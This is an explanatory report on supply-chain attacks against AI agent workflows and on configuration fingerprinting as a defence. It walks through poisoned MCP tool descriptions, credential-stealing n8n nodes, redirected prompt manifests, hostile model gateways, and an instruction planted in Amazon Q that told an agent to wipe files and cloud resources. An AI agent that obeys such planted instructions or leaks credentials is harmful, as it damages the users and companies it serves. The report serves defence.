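# Supply-chain compromise of AI agent workflows, and configuration fingerprinting as a defence

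## What an agent workflow is made of and who can change it

An agent workflow is a sequence of steps, at least one of which calls a language model that can use tools. Tools are functions that other software runs when the model calls them, such as searching a database or sending an email. Companies usually build a workflow by connecting a model from one supplier to packages, prompt templates and tool servers from others, and many of these suppliers can update their part after the company has installed it. In a supply-chain compromise, an attacker gains control of one of these parts or supplies a hostile part under a trusted name. The attacker can then change the model's input or redirect its output without altering the model itself. One defence is to record a configuration fingerprint, a cryptographic hash (or set of hashes) of the parts that determine what the agent may do, and compare later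 states of the workflow with it.

### A support workflow and its parts

An imaginary online shop uses an agent workflow to answer its customers. A customer writes to ask why a refund has not arrived. The workflow searches a vector database, which stores texts with numerical representations of their meaning so that a search can find passages on the same subject even when the wording differs. The search returns two help articles and an old support ticket about a late refund. The workflow then gives the model the shop's standing instructions (the system prompt), the customer's message, the retrieved passages and the definition of a tool called `send_email`. The model writes a reply and requests a call to `send_email` with an address, a subject and a body. An email integration, a third-party component that connects the agent to a service, sends the message from the shop's mailbox.

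The shop built all this on a low-code platform, where each step is a node that staff place on a canvas. The nodes, their settings and the connections between them make up the workflow graph.

| Part | Who writes it | Who can change it | When it loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The shop's staff, often from a template | Anyone with write access to the place that stores it | At start-up, or on each run |
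| Tool definitions | The developer of the email integration | Whoever operates or updates the tool server | When the agent connects, and at each refresh |
| Workflow graph | The shop's staff | Anyone with an editor's account on the platform | When a run starts |
| Installed packages | Outside developers | Package maintainers, once the shop installs a new version | At installation, then at start-up |
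| Model endpoint | The shop sets the address | The shop's administrators, and whoever runs the service at that address | On every call |
| Retrieved data | Staff, and customers whose tickets the shop stores | Anyone who can write to the database or file a ticket | On every message, after the search |
| Credentials | The services that issue them | The shop's administrators and the issuing services | At start-up, or when a step needs them |

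Developers of ordinary software can usually list the parts of its supply chain before release. A conventional program resolves its libraries to particular files when developers build or deploy it, while an agent collects documents, interfaces and tools as it runs, some of which it selects itself (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *SoK*). A review before launch therefore covers only some of the shop's workflow.

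Even the system prompt, which the shop seems to control completely, can be easier to alter than the code. Velida's *Preventing Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities* describes a health-tracking application whose chat agent fetches its prompt from a cloud configuration store. Someone who edited the prompt directly in the store would change the agent's behaviour from its next restart, and the code history would not record the edit. But the application defines its 12 tools in its code, so adding a tool requires a new release.

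Credentials are the odd item in the table. An attacker seldom gains much by changing them and gains a great deal by reading them.

### Hashes, signatures, registries and tokens

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same output, and with a good cryptographic hash function, it isn't feasible to find two different inputs with the same output. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns "hello" into a string beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. Comparing a prompt's current hash with an earlier one shows whether the prompt has changed, but not what changed or whether the change is harmful.

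A digital signature shows who signed a file and that nobody has altered it since. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this data. A signature does not make the file safe, however, and *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, points out that a signed tool may still contain a malicious description.

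A package registry is a public store of reusable code, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. Maintainers upload numbered versions of their packages, and an installer fetches the one a project requests, along with all the packages it depends on. A project that requests the latest version accepts whatever the maintainer's account publishes next. Pinning means accepting only the exact version or hash that somebody approved, and a lockfile records those choices for the whole tree of packages. Coding agents weaken this protection because they routinely regenerate lockfiles and install new dependencies, as *package security problems for ai agents* (2026) observes.

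An OAuth token is a string that a service, such as a mail provider, issues after a user agrees to let a program use an account. The program presents the token instead of the password. The token's scopes limit what it can be used for, such as sending mail but not reading it. Most such tokens work for whoever holds them, so a thief who copies the shop's token can send mail as the shop until the token expires or someone revokes it.

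### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The user-facing application, called the host, starts one or more clients, and each client exchanges messages with an MCP server, a program that offers tools. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) traces how a tool's text reaches the model. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a definition of each tool, which consists of its name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of its arguments. The framework that runs the agent then copies the description word for word into the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output. When the model selects a tool, the client sends a `tools/call` request, and the server's response also enters the context.

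The server's operator decides what the list contains. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the official specification, allows the set of tools to change over time. Its sample response sets a caching time of 300,000 milliseconds, so a client that honoured it could fetch a different definition five minutes after the shop's staff had read the old one. The specification recommends but does not require that servers notify clients that have subscribed to such changes. A definition can also include annotations, such as a flag that marks the tool as read-only. The Model Context Protocol project's blog (2026) describes all these flags as hints, which a client must treat as untrusted unless it trusts the server.

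### Altered parts and hostile input

Prompt injection needs no access to any of the shop's suppliers. Someone posing as a customer writes an email that contains instructions for the model, for example to forward an earlier conversation to another address. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a variant of the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot in which an attacker hides a request in an email thread, a user asks the assistant to summarise the thread, and the assistant sends earlier messages and attachments to the attacker. Every component works as shipped. In a supply-chain compromise, the customer's message may be harmless, and the hostile behaviour comes from a prompt, package or server that the shop chose to rely on.

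A hostile email usually affects only the run that processes it, whereas an altered tool definition enters the context of every run. The definition of `send_email` should stay the same from one day to the next, so software can check it against an approved version. Customers' messages are new each time, so the shop has no approved version to compare them with.

A tool description belongs to both categories. It is a component that the shop got with an integration and that a supplier can update, but it is also text that the model reads in the same context as the customer's question. An attacker who adds an instruction to send a copy of every email to an "archive" address has compromised the supply chain, and the instruction then works as a prompt injection. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) treats tool interfaces as distinct from both ordinary package dependencies and model artefacts, because the main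 risk often lies in what the agent reads.

Researchers classify such cases differently, which affects any total drawn from their numbers. Truong-Le and colleagues classify each attack by the mechanism it cannot work without, so they count a poisoned tool description as a tool attack. Their catalogue of 284 attacks has 70 in that group and 51 in a separate group for agent skills and supply chains. Counting only the second group as "supply-chain attacks" would omit many attacks that a supplier is well placed to carry out.

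Models vary greatly in whether they follow instructions in a tool's text. Shaikh and Montaruli ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models through 12 agent frameworks (counting OpenAI's plain interface as one), with a malicious server beside a legitimate one. The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of cases overall, from 0.4% with Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% with Amazon Nova Pro. The successes differed in how much harm they did. In 64.9% of them the agent had dispatched the call the attacker wanted, and in 12.1% the researchers verified that a secret had left the machine. The success rate was between 23% and 26% in nine of the frameworks. None of the 12 had a deliberate defence, but two had features that lowered the rate unintentionally. Pydantic AI rejects duplicate tool names, which reduced it to 16.6%, and AG2 constrains how tool calls are executed, which reduced it to 4.6%. A scanner that looked for suspicious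 patterns in descriptions rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios, but also 9 of 125 harmless descriptions (7.2%).

Those scanner results are a reason to check for changes as well, because comparing hashes does not require judging whether a sentence is hostile. But the comparison helps only if the first version was safe. In this experiment's basic set-up, the attacker publishes a server that the victim installs, and the server may be malicious from the first day. A fingerprint taken at installation would then record the poisoned description as the approved baseline.

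### Four places where a compromise can sit

A compromise of the shop's workflow can sit in its code, its configuration text, an endpoint or its data.

Code is the most familiar of these. If an attacker takes over the account of the email package's maintainer, the next version can add a hidden recipient to every message without changing the system prompt or the tool description. *MCP-38* (2026) lists the usual routes into an MCP server: a poisoned dependency, a stolen registry account, a look-alike name, a backdoored update or a compromised build pipeline. The campaign against users of the low-code platform n8n used malicious node packages. Snyk's training page *Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities* mentions a case closer to the shop's: an npm package named postmark-mcp that impersonated the email service Postmark and leaked its users' emails.

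Configuration text includes the system prompt, the tool definitions and the stored form of the workflow graph. Scanners for malicious code have little to detect in this text, and human readers can easily miss harmful changes. SC Media's *OWASP guides defenders on the new risks posed by AI agents* describes a demonstration by the company Pillar Security using rules files, which developers share to steer coding assistants. The researchers hid instructions in the files using invisible Unicode characters. The assistants followed the instructions and added an external script to the files they generated, without mentioning it in their replies. A person reading the rules file on a screen would not have seen the instructions, but the file's hash would have differed from that of a clean copy. In a workflow graph, the damaging edit may be a single new connection that sends the customer's message to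 a second destination.

An endpoint is the network address of a model, gateway or tool server. An attacker who changes the model's address in the shop's settings can route traffic through a relay, read every message and rewrite every reply. That edit is visible in the configuration. A change is harder to detect when the operator of the machine behind the endpoint installs different software, because the address stays the same and so do the hashes of the shop's own packages, prompts and settings.

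Data means the passages that the vector database returns. Anyone who can file a ticket that the shop stores can put text in front of the model weeks later, which is delayed prompt injection. Yang and colleagues cite AgentPoison, an attack that plants material in such a database, where it lies dormant until a query contains a trigger, with success rates above 80% in several tasks. The shop cannot freeze the database as it freezes a prompt, because it adds tickets daily and a hash of the whole database would change every day.

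A check on one part of a workflow gives little assurance about the others. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) divides an agent system into seven layers and presents a theorem that a control at one layer has no power to detect an attack localised at another. The theorem does not cover attacks that cross layers. For example, if malicious code rewrites a prompt, a check on the prompt could catch the attack.

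### How OWASP defines the risk

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, published its Top 10 for agentic applications in December 2025, with contributions from more than 100 researchers and practitioners, according to OWASP (2025). Entry ASI04, "Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities", concerns third-party agents, tools and related artefacts that may be "malicious, compromised, or tampered with in transit" (quoted in Cox, 2026, *Attacking & Threat Modeling The Agentic Top Ten*). The entry covers models and their weights, datasets, plug-ins, other agents, MCP interfaces, registries and update channels, including parts that load during a run. OWASP's separate list for language-model applications also has a supply-chain entry, but Cox notes that it focuses on static dependencies.

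Both lists have a separate entry for prompt injection, or the hijacking of an agent's goals, but their examples separate the categories less clearly. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) illustrates ASI04 with an exploit of an MCP server for GitHub. In Sotiropoulos's later account of such an attack, crafted metadata or parameters cause the tool to return output that suggests further actions, and the agent performs them with its own credentials. The attack, as described, does not require anyone to alter the server. If the server was unaltered, this was a prompt injection delivered through a trusted tool, and the tool's fingerprint would still have matched.

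ASI04 recommends controlling prompts and other text the way developers already control packages. Velida quotes ASI04's instruction to "Pin prompts, tools, and configs by content hash and commit ID", along with advice to sign prompts and tool definitions, re-check hashes while the system runs, and roll back automatically when a hash changes or the agent's behaviour drifts.

### What the evidence can establish

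It is largely unclear whether such controls work. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 pairings of an attack with a proposed safeguard. Of these, 278 had been tested directly in the sources, and the reviewers rated the protection as strong in 32.

Incident reports establish that a compromise took place, and often how, but they cover only the cases that somebody noticed and chose to publish, so they give no rate. Registry counts can give a rate, such as the share of tools whose descriptions changed within a month, but they cannot show why a maintainer made an edit, and ordinary maintenance can produce the same kind of change as an attack. Experiments show what a defence catches under conditions and against attacks that the researchers chose. A proof can cover every case that meets its assumptions, but those assumptions may exclude the cases that occur in practice. Totals from the research literature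 are weaker evidence of danger than they look. Truong-Le and colleagues warn that their frequencies reflect what researchers have written about, and their catalogue combines attacks seen in the wild with laboratory demonstrations and theoretical proposals.

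## Incident reports from low-code platforms: malicious and injected nodes

In January 2026, the security company Endor Labs found npm packages that stole credentials from users of the low-code platform n8n. An n8n server stores a company's workflow graphs, credentials and node code, so a malicious node can reach much more than its own step. Such a node can get into a workflow in three ways: someone installs a malicious package, someone imports a template that contains the node, or an intruder exploits a platform flaw to edit the stored workflow.

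### How n8n loads a community node

A community node is an n8n node that an outside developer publishes as an npm package. The developer lists the package's nodes and credential forms in `package.json`, as n8n's *Submit community nodes* specifies. Once an administrator installs the package, n8n reads this file and shows the node in the workflow editor, where it looks the same as an official one.

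*n8mare on auth street* (Raj and Plate, 2026), Endor Labs' report on the campaign, traces what then happens to a user's credentials. When the user fills in the node's form, n8n encrypts the values and saves them in its database, and the workflow holds only a reference to them. When the workflow runs, n8n calls the node's `execute()` function, which requests the credentials. n8n decrypts them with its master key and passes them to the node in readable form, because the node cannot log in to an advertising account with an encrypted token. The encryption therefore protects the credentials from someone who copies only the database, but not from whoever wrote the node.

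The node also runs with the same privileges as n8n, and no sandbox separates it from the rest of the platform. It can read files and environment variables on the server and connect to any outside address. *Risks*, in n8n's own documentation, warns that community nodes have full access to the machine and can do anything on it, including malicious actions. If the imaginary shop installed a community node to send its refund emails, the node's developer would gain access to every file that n8n can read.

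### The fake Google Ads node

The main package in the campaign had a name made of random letters, `n8n-nodes-hfgjf-irtuinvcm-lasdqewriit`, but it appeared in the editor as "Google Ads". Its form asked for the details a real Google Ads integration needs, including a developer token, a client secret and a refresh token, and also had a "License Key" field. n8n encrypted and stored these values as usual, and nothing left the server at this stage.

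When the user ran the workflow, the node requested the credentials through n8n's standard function and sent them to the attacker's server, along with the machine's hostname and MAC address. The attacker had named the function that did this `validateLicense`, so the outgoing request could pass for a licence check. The refresh token was probably the most valuable item, because a thief can use it to get new access tokens after the old ones expire.

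Raj and Plate did not consider the package very advanced. It had no proper description, and the attacker had accidentally published files that let the researchers reconstruct the original source code. The researchers warn that a single hostile node can give an attacker access to all of a company's connected services. A node's privileges do allow this, but the reconstructed code requested only the Google Ads credentials from n8n. The attack also didn't need a language model in the workflow, so it is evidence about the platforms on which companies build agents, not about the manipulation of agents.

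Endor Labs lists nine malicious packages. The Hacker News, a security news site, first reported eight and said four more from the same publishers looked suspicious. Endor Labs then confirmed that one of the four belonged to the campaign and judged the other three harmless.

The number of victims is unknown, and download counts are a poor estimate of it. npm counts a download each time anyone fetches a package's file, including mirrors, security scanners and researchers. The Hacker News reported 4,241 total downloads for the Google Ads package, while Endor Labs reported 3,498 in one week. Another package in the campaign had 8,385 total downloads but only 80 in the week that Endor Labs recorded. It had 77 versions, far more than any other package on the list, and automated systems that fetch every new version could have produced much of that total. To become a victim, someone had to install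 the package in n8n, add the node to a workflow, enter real credentials and run it.

Other malicious n8n packages appeared later in the year, and they did not depend on a form. OSV's *MAL-2026-6071* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages, describes a node that collects the server's cloud credentials and returns them in the workflow's output, which platforms typically log. The node's author labelled it a proof of concept. The package in OSV's *MAL-2026-10774* (2026) declares a harmless "API Finder" node, but the package's main file gives an attacker remote control of the machine when a program loads it. A reviewer who read only the declared node's code would miss this.

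### Templates and inherited flaws

n8n users can export a workflow graph as a JSON file, a structured text file. Other users import the file and fill in their own credentials. A template of this kind can do harm without any community package, because the settings of a built-in node may contain a script or the address of an outside server. If the shop took its first fingerprint after the import, the baseline would already include the harmful node.

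The main evidence on templates concerns carelessly written ones. Fendley, Liu and colleagues (*Comment and Control*, 2026) built JAW, a program that searches for agent workflows an outsider can hijack. They ran it on n8n's public templates and on workflows for GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service. A GitHub workflow can call reusable components, also known as Actions, that other people maintain.

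JAW first checks whether an outsider's text, such as a comment on a public project, can reach the agent, and what the text must contain to trigger it. It then runs the workflow in an isolated copy with fake secrets and records the prompt that the model receives and which tools work. Finally, a language model writes an attack text and revises it after each failure. An attack counted as successful only if it had a concrete effect, such as a fake secret appearing in a comment that an outsider could read.

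The researchers found that 4,174 of 112,568 GitHub workflows (3.7%) and eight of 9,154 n8n templates (0.09%) could be hijacked. Both totals include workflows that contain no agent, so the rates among agent workflows must be higher. One of the eight n8n templates lets people chat with a database, and an outsider could use it to run their own database commands. Another is a Telegram security bot through which an outsider could run commands on the server.

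These numbers do not measure how many workflows were written with malicious intent, because Fendley and colleagues assume that the workflow's owner is honest and that the attacker is an outside user with no editing rights. The findings involve only 15 widely used Actions and two official n8n nodes, which suggests that most owners inherited the weakness by copying a template or calling a shared component. One of the 15 Actions was Google's official Action for its Gemini coding agent. It marked outsiders' text as untrusted and restricted the agent to a short list of commands, but the researchers still got it to publish credentials. Google has since fixed the flaw.

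The attack works on the approved version, so the fingerprint would still match. Pinning could prolong the problem, because a repair to a shared Action can protect every workflow that calls it, but a pinned workflow will keep the flaw until its owner approves the repaired version. When the paper appeared, the researchers had received seven acknowledgements and seven fixes or mitigations.

### Intruders who exploit the platform

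An intruder who gains control of the platform can edit a workflow without publishing anything. The clearest official record of this risk is the entry for CVE-2025-68613, a flaw in n8n, in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). According to NVD, a logged-in user could write an expression in a workflow's settings that n8n would run as code with n8n's own privileges. NVD lists "modification of workflows" among the possible effects. n8n's developers fixed the flaw in versions 1.120.4, 1.121.1 and 1.122.0. On 11 March 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of those that attackers are known to have exploited.

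Attackers exploited at least four flaws in Langflow, an open-source visual tool for building agents, during 2026. Three of these allowed people without an account to run code on the server:

- CISA listed CVE-2026-33017 in March. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog*, explains that versions before 1.9.0 accepted data containing Python code through a public endpoint and ran the code without a sandbox.
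- CISA listed CVE-2026-9198 in August. It affects versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026).
- Attacks on CVE-2026-0768 had begun by 1 September, as reported by Arghire (2026), in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*.

By contrast, CVE-2026-55255 let a logged-in user run another user's flow (Langflow's word for a workflow) by giving its ID, according to NVD. The flow would run with its owner's credentials. The attacker does not need to change the flow, so its fingerprint would still match.

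Clark (2026), in *Understanding Langflow CVE-2026-55255*, describes first-hand how one attacker used two of these flaws. On 25 June 2026 the security company Sysdig watched the attacker obtain a list of flow IDs from an exposed Langflow server and then send two requests that told other users' flows to leak their API keys. The attacker spent far more effort on CVE-2026-33017. In each attempt to exploit it, the attacker's request included a custom component, the Langflow equivalent of a node, whose only purpose was to download further malware. Clark does not report that the attacker altered any stored flow, and concludes that the attacker wanted the server's computing power and the keys stored in its flows.

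The closest public case to an inserted node comes from Node-RED, a visual programming tool common in industrial and home automation. Help Net Security's *Attackers exploit critical Node-RED flaw to deploy Linux bot and backdoors (CVE-2026-58115)* (2026) describes an attack on 30 October on a decoy server belonging to the security company VulnCheck. The attacker used a single request to deploy a complete flow, in which one node started automatically and triggered another that ran a command. The same address targeted the flaw 16 times in three days. However, the attacker added a new flow rather than inserting a node into an existing one, and no agent was involved. Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* describes a similar campaign against ComfyUI, a node-based image generation tool, in which a scanner installed malicious nodes on exposed servers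 to mine cryptocurrency.

As of early December 2026, there is no known public report of an intruder quietly inserting a node into an existing agent workflow. The reported flaws would have allowed it, because anyone who can run code with the platform's privileges can usually change the workflows it stores. Most of the attackers in these reports had little reason to insert a node, because code execution already gave them the server and its keys. An inserted node is more useful to someone who wants to read a company's messages for months or influence its replies. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that this has not happened, because a victim without an earlier copy of the workflow might never notice the change.

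### A node between the search and the model

Suppose an intruder does this to the shop. The intruder removes the connection from the database search to the model and adds a node called "Format passages" between them, connected to both. The new node can be one of n8n's built-in types with a short script in its settings, so the list of installed packages stays the same.

A customer now asks why a refund has not arrived. The new node receives the customer's message, the two help articles and the old support ticket, sends a copy to the intruder's server and passes the originals on. The model gets the same input as before, so it requests the usual call to `send_email` and the customer receives an ordinary, correct reply. The intruder collects every customer's message and every ticket that the search returns. A model that is better at resisting prompt injection would make no difference, because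 the intruder isn't trying to influence the model.

The node can also rewrite what it receives. If a help article allows refunds for 30 days, the node can change the number to 14 before the text reaches the model. The model then writes an email that refuses a valid refund and cites the shop's policy. The article in the database is still correct, so staff investigating a complaint would probably suspect that the model had made a mistake. The node could instead add an instruction to the passage, such as one to email the customer's details to another address. This would be a prompt injection, and it would succeed only if the model followed the instruction.

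This node cannot read the shop's system prompt if the prompt is kept in the model node's settings, because it then does not pass through the new connection. A node from a malicious community package would be less limited, because its code runs with the platform's privileges.

*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026), a study of 6,003 public n8n workflows that use language models, suggests that the extra node would be easy to overlook. The workflows contain 104,743 executable nodes, or about 17 each. The most common arrangement, found in 27.11% of cases, places the model between two logic nodes, which transform data or decide where it goes next. "Format passages" would look like one of these.

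Tang and colleagues also found that in 68.32% of the workflows, the model's output could reach an external action, such as an email or a database entry, without passing through a person. Only 2.78% had a human approval step. These are public templates, many of which may be tutorials or demonstrations, and companies may add approval steps in production. But approval would not help the shop much, because the employee would see only the finished email. If the node only copies data, that email is identical to the correct one. If the node has changed the refund period, the employee would have to know the policy to notice.

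The shop could still detect the change in other ways. The new node is visible to anyone who opens the workflow in the editor, and its traffic goes to an unfamiliar server. A hash of the workflow graph would also change when the intruder saved the edit. The shop would have to check installed packages separately, because an update could introduce hostile code without changing the hash.

### n8n's controls in late 2026

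n8n still allows community packages by default on servers that customers run themselves, including packages that it has not reviewed. n8n's *Nodes*, a list of the platform's settings, shows that an administrator can disable all community packages or only the unverified ones. Either choice would have blocked the fake Google Ads node. n8n also maintains a list of packages that nobody can install, some of them because they are malicious, according to n8n's *Blocklist*, but a package can get onto that list only after someone has identified it.

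These settings do not affect an intruder who uses built-in nodes. By default, n8n does not load the built-in node that runs commands on the server, which removes the simplest way to repeat the Node-RED attack. But the shop's intruder can copy the customers' messages without that node, using an ordinary web request.

Verified nodes are community nodes that n8n has reviewed. Under n8n's *Verification guidelines*, their code may not read files or environment variables, and their packages may not depend on other packages. Each package should normally connect to a single service, and n8n doesn't currently accept nodes that control a workflow's logic. Since 1 May 2026, authors who want verification must also publish through GitHub Actions with a provenance attestation, a signed statement that links the package to its source code and build process.

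The fake Google Ads node would probably have failed this review because it lacked the required documentation, but a more careful attacker could supply it. The attacker needed only n8n's standard credential function and a web request to steal the credentials, not access to files or environment variables. A reviewer would have had to notice that a Google Ads node was contacting a server that did not belong to Google. The attestation, like any signature, would not have shown that the code was safe.

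Since version 2.21.0, n8n has let administrators write a fixed list of community packages, with an optional version and SHA-512 checksum for each. At every start-up, n8n installs missing packages, corrects wrong versions and removes any package not on the list, as n8n's *Environment variable installation* explains. Pinning a version this way would prevent a maintainer's hostile update from replacing an approved version. But the feature is off by default, and if the administrator gives no version for a package that n8n has not reviewed, n8n installs whichever version npm supplies. The list covers only packages, so the shop's server would start normally with "Format passages" in the workflow.

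Customers are still mostly responsible for isolating nodes themselves. n8n's verification rules restrict what an author may submit, but its documentation describes community nodes as having full access to the machine. Raj and Plate recommend monitoring the server's outgoing traffic and giving each workflow separate accounts with as few permissions as possible. For customers who could not fix the n8n flaw immediately, NVD suggested restricting the server's operating-system privileges and network access, but warned that some risk would remain. If the shop allowed connections only to the services it uses, "Format passages" could no longer send data to the intruder's own server, but it could still change the refund period and send copies to an account the intruder had opened with one of those services.

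## Incident reports on prompts and model gateways: altered instructions and redirected traffic

The "Format passages" node could copy only what passed through it, but a hostile relay at the model's address handles every request and reply in full. Attackers can gain this access by changing a stored prompt that sets the model's address, or by running or compromising the gateway between the shop and the model provider.

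### How a shared prompt can redirect an agent

LangChain, which makes software for building agents, runs a platform called LangSmith with a public hub where developers share prompts. An application can fetch a prompt from the hub through LangSmith's software development kit (SDK), which downloads a manifest containing the prompt, model settings and descriptions of the software objects that load with the prompt. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2582* (2026), an advisory on the flaw CVE-2026-45134, recommends treating a manifest as executable configuration rather than plain text.

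Suppose the shop uses a public prompt for writing polite refund emails. An attack could then proceed as follows:

1. The attacker takes over the account of the prompt's author and edits the manifest. The wording of the prompt stays the same, but a new setting gives the attacker's server as the model's base URL, the address to which requests go.
2. The shop's application requests the prompt by its owner and name, as it does at every start-up.
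3. The SDK reads the manifest and builds the objects it names, using the arguments it supplies. One of these objects is the client that sends requests to the model, and its base URL is now the attacker's.
4. When a customer writes in, the client sends the system prompt, the message and the retrieved passages to the attacker's server. The request may also contain the shop's key for the model provider.

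With that key, the attacker's server could get a genuine reply from the provider and return it, so the customer would receive a normal email.

The SDK supports custom base URLs by design. The flaw was that earlier versions treated a stranger's prompt the same way as one from the company's own staff. An application was exposed if it pulled a public prompt by owner and name, an untrusted or compromised account had published or modified that prompt, and the application used it without checking its contents. Two optional settings increased the danger. One let the SDK build a wider range of objects, and the other let a manifest read the server's environment variables, where companies often keep their keys. The advisory describes what an attacker could do but lists no victims.

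LangChain's fix blocks pulls of public prompts by default, from version 0.8.0 of the Python SDK and 0.6.0 of the JavaScript SDK. A developer who wants a public prompt must set an option whose name begins with "dangerously", and OSV advises doing so only after reviewing the prompt itself, not just its publisher. A review covers only the version that somebody read, so the shop could hash the manifest at each run to detect later edits. The hash would have to cover the whole manifest, because this attack does not change the text of the prompt.

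The block does not apply to prompts from the company's own organisation. An attacker with a leaked LangSmith key or an employee's account could push a malicious prompt, and the SDK would load it without a warning. Under the advisory, customers are responsible for protecting their accounts and reviewing prompts like code. Account theft is a realistic risk. Miggo Security found a separate LangSmith flaw, CVE-2026-25750, that let an attacker take over a logged-in user's account if the user clicked a malicious link. LangChain fixed it in December 2025. Before then, an attacker who took over the account of someone with permission to edit prompts could have pushed a malicious one.

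LangSmith's hub had a similar problem earlier, in 2024. Noma Security discovered that anyone could share an agent there with a preset proxy server, and named the flaw AgentSmith. The Hacker News (2025) explains that if a visitor clicked "Try It" and typed a prompt, it would pass through the attacker's proxy, along with any attachments and possibly an OpenAI key. A user who cloned the agent into a company's systems would also copy the proxy setting, so the leak would continue there. Hackread's *AgentSmith Flaw in LangSmith's Prompt Hub Exposed User API Keys, Data* adds that the proxy could also have altered the model's replies, but neither Noma nor LangChain found evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

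Noma reported AgentSmith on 29 October 2024. On 6 November, LangChain deployed a fix that included a warning for users who tried to clone an agent with a custom proxy. A warning helps only if someone sees it, so the 2026 fix, which refuses the request, is better suited to applications that pull prompts through the SDK unattended.

### The instruction planted in Amazon Q

In July 2025, an attacker put a hostile instruction into an official release of the extension that adds Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer, to the Visual Studio Code editor. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the extension's build system had a GitHub token with overly broad permissions. The attacker used it to commit malicious code to the extension's public repository, and the release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

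404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* quotes the instruction, which told an agent in ordinary English to return the computer to a near-factory state and delete files and cloud resources. Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* uses public commits to show how the attacker meant to run it. The extension would start Amazon's command-line agent with all its tools approved in advance and requests for confirmation turned off, and give it the instruction. The agent would choose the commands itself, so the attacker did not have to write a program that deleted anything.

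The extension's main code contained only a downloader, which fetched the file with the instruction from a separately tagged copy of the repository during production builds but not during tests. The attacker committed the instruction on 13 July, and Amazon released the bad version, 1.84.0, on 17 July. Amazon's developers removed the downloader the next day and released version 1.85.0 about 31 hours after 1.84.0.

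AWS reports that a syntax error stopped the code from running, so it changed nothing on customers' systems. The attacker delivered a hostile instruction through an official update, but it is unknown whether the agent would have obeyed it. The attacker told 404 Media that they wanted to expose Amazon's "security theater" and that much worse damage had been possible.

A customer who checked the hash of version 1.84.0 against Amazon's own copy would have found a match, because Amazon itself had distributed the altered file. Pinning version 1.83.0 would have kept the instruction out, at least until somebody approved the update. A reviewer who compared the finished packages of the two releases, and not just the main source code, could have found the new text.

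### What a gateway can read and change

A model gateway, or router, accepts model requests at one address and passes them to one or more providers. Developers use gateways to manage keys, cut costs, switch between models and fall back on another provider when one fails, as *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) explains.

The gateway can read and change the full text of requests and replies, although encryption hides it from outsiders. The shop's application opens an encrypted connection to the gateway, which decrypts the request, selects a provider account, attaches that account's key and sends the request on through a second encrypted connection. The reply returns the same way. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that the agent cannot tell whether it has received the provider's exact reply or a substitute.

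If the shop's model requests a call to `send_email` with the customer's address, the gateway can replace that address with another. The call still fits the tool's schema, so the email integration sends the message. The configuration fingerprint still matches, and there is no approved version of the model's reply to compare it with, just as there is none for a customer's message.

*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026), a study of third-party routers, reports that no model provider uses cryptography to protect replies from changes on the way to the client. A request may also pass through several routers. In an example from the study, repeated in Crosley's commentary *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a developer buys access from a reseller, which uses an aggregator, which uses the routing service OpenRouter, which contacts the company that hosts the model. The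 developer sets only the first address and cannot see the rest of the chain, although each company in it can read and alter everything that passes through.

### hermes-px and LiteLLM

In April 2026, a package called hermes-px appeared on PyPI. It offered free model access through Tor, a network that hides users' internet addresses. Korolevski (2026) analysed the package for the security company JFrog and found that it sent requests to a private AI service at a Tunisian university without permission. It also copied every conversation to the attacker's database. These copies did not go through Tor, so the attacker also received users' real addresses.

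Theft was the main harm, but hermes-px also altered the traffic it carried. It placed hidden instructions before the user's messages, including a system prompt of about 246,000 characters that the attacker had adapted from Anthropic's Claude. It also replaced the names OpenAI and ChatGPT in the replies with invented ones. The attacker seems to have made these changes to pass the service off as an original product. The published analyses describe no altered tool calls, but a program that can change names in a reply could change a command or a bank account number just as easily.

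SafeDep's *Malicious hermes-px on PyPI Steals AI Conversations* found 19 conversations in the attacker's database, dated from 1 to 3 April. The first version of hermes-px went online late on 3 April, so the earliest conversations cannot have come from people who installed it from PyPI, and may have been the attacker's own tests. The attacker uploaded all four versions within 46 minutes, and the first already contained the code that stole conversations, so no clean version existed to use as a baseline.

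LiteLLM, by contrast, is a legitimate and popular gateway that companies run on their own servers. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* traces the attack to an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner that many projects run automatically before each release. A scanner needs access to the system it inspects, and the attackers used that access to steal the credentials for publishing LiteLLM.

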